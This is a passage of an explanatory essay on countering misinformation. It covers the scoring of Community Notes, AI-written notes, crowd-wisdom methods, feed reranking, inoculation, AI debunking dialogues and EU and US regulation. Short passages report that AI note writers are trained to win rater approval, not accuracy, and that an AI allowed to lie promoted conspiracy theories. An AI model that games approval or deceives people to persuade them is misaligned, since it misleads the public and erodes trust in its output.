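| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95% | 70% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 15% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 79% | 70% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.40 | 0 |
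| Note term | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but it fails because its note term is only 0.35, while note B passes with fewer supporters. Note A's viewpoint of −0.40 adds 0.40 to its ratings from the left and subtracts 0.40 from those on the right, which produces the 95% on the left (0.2 + 0.35 + 0.40) and the 15% on the right (0.2 + 0.35 − 0.40). Another thousand left-leaning raters with the same opinion of note A would not raise its note term.

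The real program also penalises large terms, and penalises note terms five times as heavily as viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that this is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. Note B would therefore need 36 real ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40.

A helpful rating can also lower a note's score. Suppose a rater has a rater term of 0.1 and shares the note's viewpoint, which adds 0.4 to her predicted rating. Subtracting these and the overall mean of 0.2 from her rating of 1 leaves 0.3 for the note itself. That is below the 0.40 threshold, so her rating can disqualify a note that had only just reached it.

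Wojcik and colleagues tested bridging with surveys and an experiment on Twitter. Survey participants who saw a note chosen this way were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In the Twitter experiment, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Compared with simpler ways of choosing notes, bridging raised the share of people who found the notes helpful by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

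### Accuracy, coverage and speed

The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate. In a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), which Laprevotte cites, medical professionals checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 98% of them accurate.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined which posts get notes, using 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check in early 2026. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, which implies that about four in five notes were on false posts. More than a third of the notes on true posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok's judgments are imperfect, however. An earlier version agreed with professional fact-checkers on 58% of posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59%).

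Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming these posts, but X never displays confirming notes. About half of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict were true, so many people were doubting something they should have believed, which harms truth-tracking as much as believing something false.

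Notes also arrive late. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before the ratings produce a verdict. About 88% of the notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. Grok, by comparison, usually answered within a minute.

The delay explains much of the disagreement about whether notes slow the spread of false posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes in 2023. They compared each post that received a public note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Posts got 46.1% fewer reposts than expected after a note appeared, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole life, which means about three-quarters of the expected reposts came before the note.

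Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that when X expanded Community Notes, engagement with misleading posts fell no faster than engagement with other fact-checked posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research group first reported a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

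These results can all be right, because notes may substantially reduce the spread of individual posts but appear on too few to have much effect across the platform. If 7.0% of false posts get a note, and each note prevents 11.6% of a post's reposts, total reposts of false posts fall by only 0.8%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since posts with notes tend to be more popular than average.

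### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them, and X opened the programme to AI writers in September of that year. The platform's own team describes the results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The number of notes made public each day has risen by 86%. In June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of these notes while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. On 42% of the posts with a public note, no human had proposed one.

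Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, although the difference was smallest on the right. A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes), probably because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

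Ratings measure approval, and neither study checked whether the AI notes were true. Miller and colleagues train their system on what raters have found helpful, which rewards winning approval, much as preference training does. Bridging should make flattery harder, because a note that pleases one side at the other's expense usually fails. It offers less protection against an inaccurate but confidently worded note that cites a source few raters open.

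### Agreement between camps is not truth

Notes can also fail to win agreement among raters because too few people rate them. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and asked 382 other people how plausible each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Public notes appeared on 10.5% of the posts that were easy to check, but on only 4.6% of those that were both plausible and hard to check. Volunteers wrote notes just as often on claims that were hard to check, but those notes received fewer ratings.

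Wack and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the posts and found no clear sign that the harder claims were more often true. If they were, the volunteers would have been right to hold back. Two people who judged the same post agreed very little about its difficulty, but random errors like this tend to hide a relationship rather than create one.

AI writers may not cover the claims that raters neglect. To save volunteers' time, the Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to end up with a public note and skips most of the others in its largest feed. If raters neglect plausible claims that are hard to check, a system that learns from their behaviour may skip those claims too.

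The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, points out a different problem in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026). Meta based its method on X's, which describes all disagreement with a single number. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics, that number may reflect only one of these divisions, or something as trivial as opinions about a soccer star. A note could then win support from both ends of the scale while misleading people about a minority that has few raters.

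Coordinated groups can also manipulate the ratings. Laprevotte proposes a faster rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. One of its safeguards requires that one more hostile rating would not change the result. On X's data, the rule would have published 35,945 more notes over about ten months. In simulated attacks, it cut one account's success rate at suppressing notes from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the success rate of five accounts working together to promote a note from 4.0% to 17.7%.

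Even with perfect raters and no manipulation, bridging can remove only errors that divide people. If both camps believe the same false rumour, a note repeating it will score highly.

### When the majority is wrong

Majorities are least reliable on questions where most people share a misleading piece of evidence. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recover the right answer from the same crowd. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

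Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% say yes. On average, they predict that 75% will say yes. "No" therefore gets 35% of the answers when people expected it to get 25%, so the method selects "no".

To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65% would say yes even if it were not, because the city is so famous. People know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. Before considering their own knowledge, they give "yes" a 44% chance of being correct. Those whose knowledge points to "yes" then predict that 78% of people will say yes, while those whose knowledge points to "no" predict 70%. The average prediction is 75%.

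Every prediction of the share of people answering "yes" is a weighted average of 65% and 90%, so the average prediction lies between the two. If the true answer is "no", 65% answer "yes", which is less than the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular, meaning that more people chose it than predicted. If the true answer is "yes", 90% answer "yes", which is more than the average prediction, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

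In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News. If the majority got 30 of 100 questions wrong, the method would get about 24 wrong.

The method assumes that people answer honestly, reason sensibly from what they know and have a realistic idea of how others would answer in each case. When they don't, it can choose a wrong minority answer over a correct majority one. Suppose the true answer to another question is "yes" and 65% of people know it, but everyone overestimates that share as 75%. The numbers are the same as before, so the method again picks "no".

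Such mistakes are common on sensitive subjects. The young married men in the Saudi experiment, for example, badly underestimated how many others supported women working outside the home. A group that wants "no" to win could also cheat by voting for it and predicting that hardly anyone else will. The method therefore seems better suited to a panel of doctors than to a public vote on immigration, where people have more reason to misreport both their views and their predictions.

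### Changing the order of a feed

Notes and votes deal with one claim at a time. A platform can also change which kinds of post people see first. This matters because engagement ranking tends to favour angry posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested such a change on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as the pages loaded.

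A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with the flagged posts moved far down, and others spent it with more of them near the top. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds did not change.

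People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the first effect to reversing about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The confidence interval for that effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the real effect could be very small. People were also less angry and sad while using the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Changing the feed had no detectable effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

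The experiment measured feelings but not accuracy, and a post's tone doesn't show whether it is true. If a politician really has called for violence, a ranking that pushes down angry posts about it could leave people calmer but less well informed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran for six months on three platforms around the same election, did measure news knowledge. Its alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties but had no effect on that knowledge.

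One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed no posts, because removal could raise concerns about censorship. Reordering is milder than removal, but few people scroll far enough to see a post that has dropped a hundred places.

### Helping people judge for themselves

Accuracy prompts are among the easiest ways to help an audience. Before people decide what to share, a platform asks them to judge whether a headline is accurate, which reminds them to think about truth. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. For example, if people intended to share 30% of false headlines without a prompt, they would intend to share 27% with one.

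Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden (2021) ran an independent replication and at first found no effect among 701 people. A small effect appeared after they added 882 more. Prompts therefore probably work, but only a little. They change what people pay attention to, not what they know, so they cannot help someone who has thought about a false claim and still believes it.

Inoculation teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique, such as a false choice between two options, by showing them a harmless example and explaining how it works. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short inoculation videos and ran them as advertisements on YouTube. When asked a question within a day, viewers were about 5% better at identifying the techniques than people who had not seen the videos. In experiments by Maertens and colleagues (2021) with a game based on the same idea, the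 benefit lasted for three months if people took regular tests, but faded within two months if they did not.

Recognising a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is false, since true messages can also use emotional language or offer a stark choice. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any news false, without getting better at telling true from false. But Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 inoculation experiments and found that people did get better at telling them apart and did not become more distrustful in general. The newer analysis uses more evidence and covers more than games, so inoculation probably helps somewhat.

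As Wack and Warren report, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all made people doubt true information as well as false information.

Conversations with an AI have produced much larger effects. In the 2024 experiments by Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three exchanges. In the original report, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. Science's notice about errors in the data applies to these figures.

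The AI could respond to each person's reasons, which a printed fact-check cannot do. Follow-up experiments suggest that the facts mattered most. In one, the AI had to persuade people without evidence, and the effect disappeared. In another, by Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025), people changed their minds just as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert.

These dialogues are hard to use outside a laboratory because people have to choose to take part. Researchers paid participants to explain a belief and listen to a rebuttal, but a convinced believer has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue with him. The effect also depends on who controls the chatbot, since the 2026 experiments found that an AI allowed to lie could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could debunk them.

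### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers a technique only if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that gives a voter seven inaccurate claims about rail fares and moves her opinion by 16 points would probably not fall under the ban, because it would be hard to show that she suffered significant harm.

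The Act's transparency duties, scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026, cover more ordinary cases. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) must disclose that it is fake. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

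The Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements such as testing and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027 and giving existing systems more time to add the marks.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and civic discourse. These platforms must also explain the main factors in their ranking, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data. The feed option may change opinions less than its supporters hope, since turning off X's ranking had no detectable effect on people who had been using it.

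The EU has also regulated political advertising since October 2025. Advertisements must show who paid for them, and campaigns may use personal data to target people only if those people have explicitly agreed. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, which kept honest campaigns as well as misleading ones off their advertising systems.

American rules are narrower. Since July 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot that poses as a human to deceive someone in order to influence a vote or a sale. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent. Neither rule limits how persuasive an AI system may be if it identifies itself as AI and has the required consent.

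### The free-expression objection

If a government can punish false political claims, officials must decide which claims are false, and they may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer. The US Supreme Court took this danger seriously in United States v. Alvarez (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. According to the main opinion, the usual remedy for false speech is true speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content, also on free-speech grounds.

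Supporters of regulation can reply that rules about disclosure and design do not require officials to decide what is true. For example, an inspector can check whether a chatbot identified itself or whether a platform offered a feed that does not use profiling. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading verification badges, a poor record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, without having to judge whether any post was true. American officials still attacked the fine as censorship.

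A vague duty to reduce risks to civic discourse gives a regulator much more room to press platforms to hide lawful posts than a duty to publish ranking rules or open data to researchers does. Community Notes avoids an official verdict by adding speech and leaving the original post up. People consulted by the Oversight Board generally supported this approach but doubted that it could be the main defence against misinformation.

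Rules that don't require anyone to judge whether a claim is true, such as AI labelling rules, may also have little effect on whether people believe true claims. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, with labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author, or with no label. Most people believed the labels, but the arguments were equally persuasive with either label or none. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. People have a good claim to know who is speaking, and a label can give them that information, but they still have to work out whether what they are told is true.
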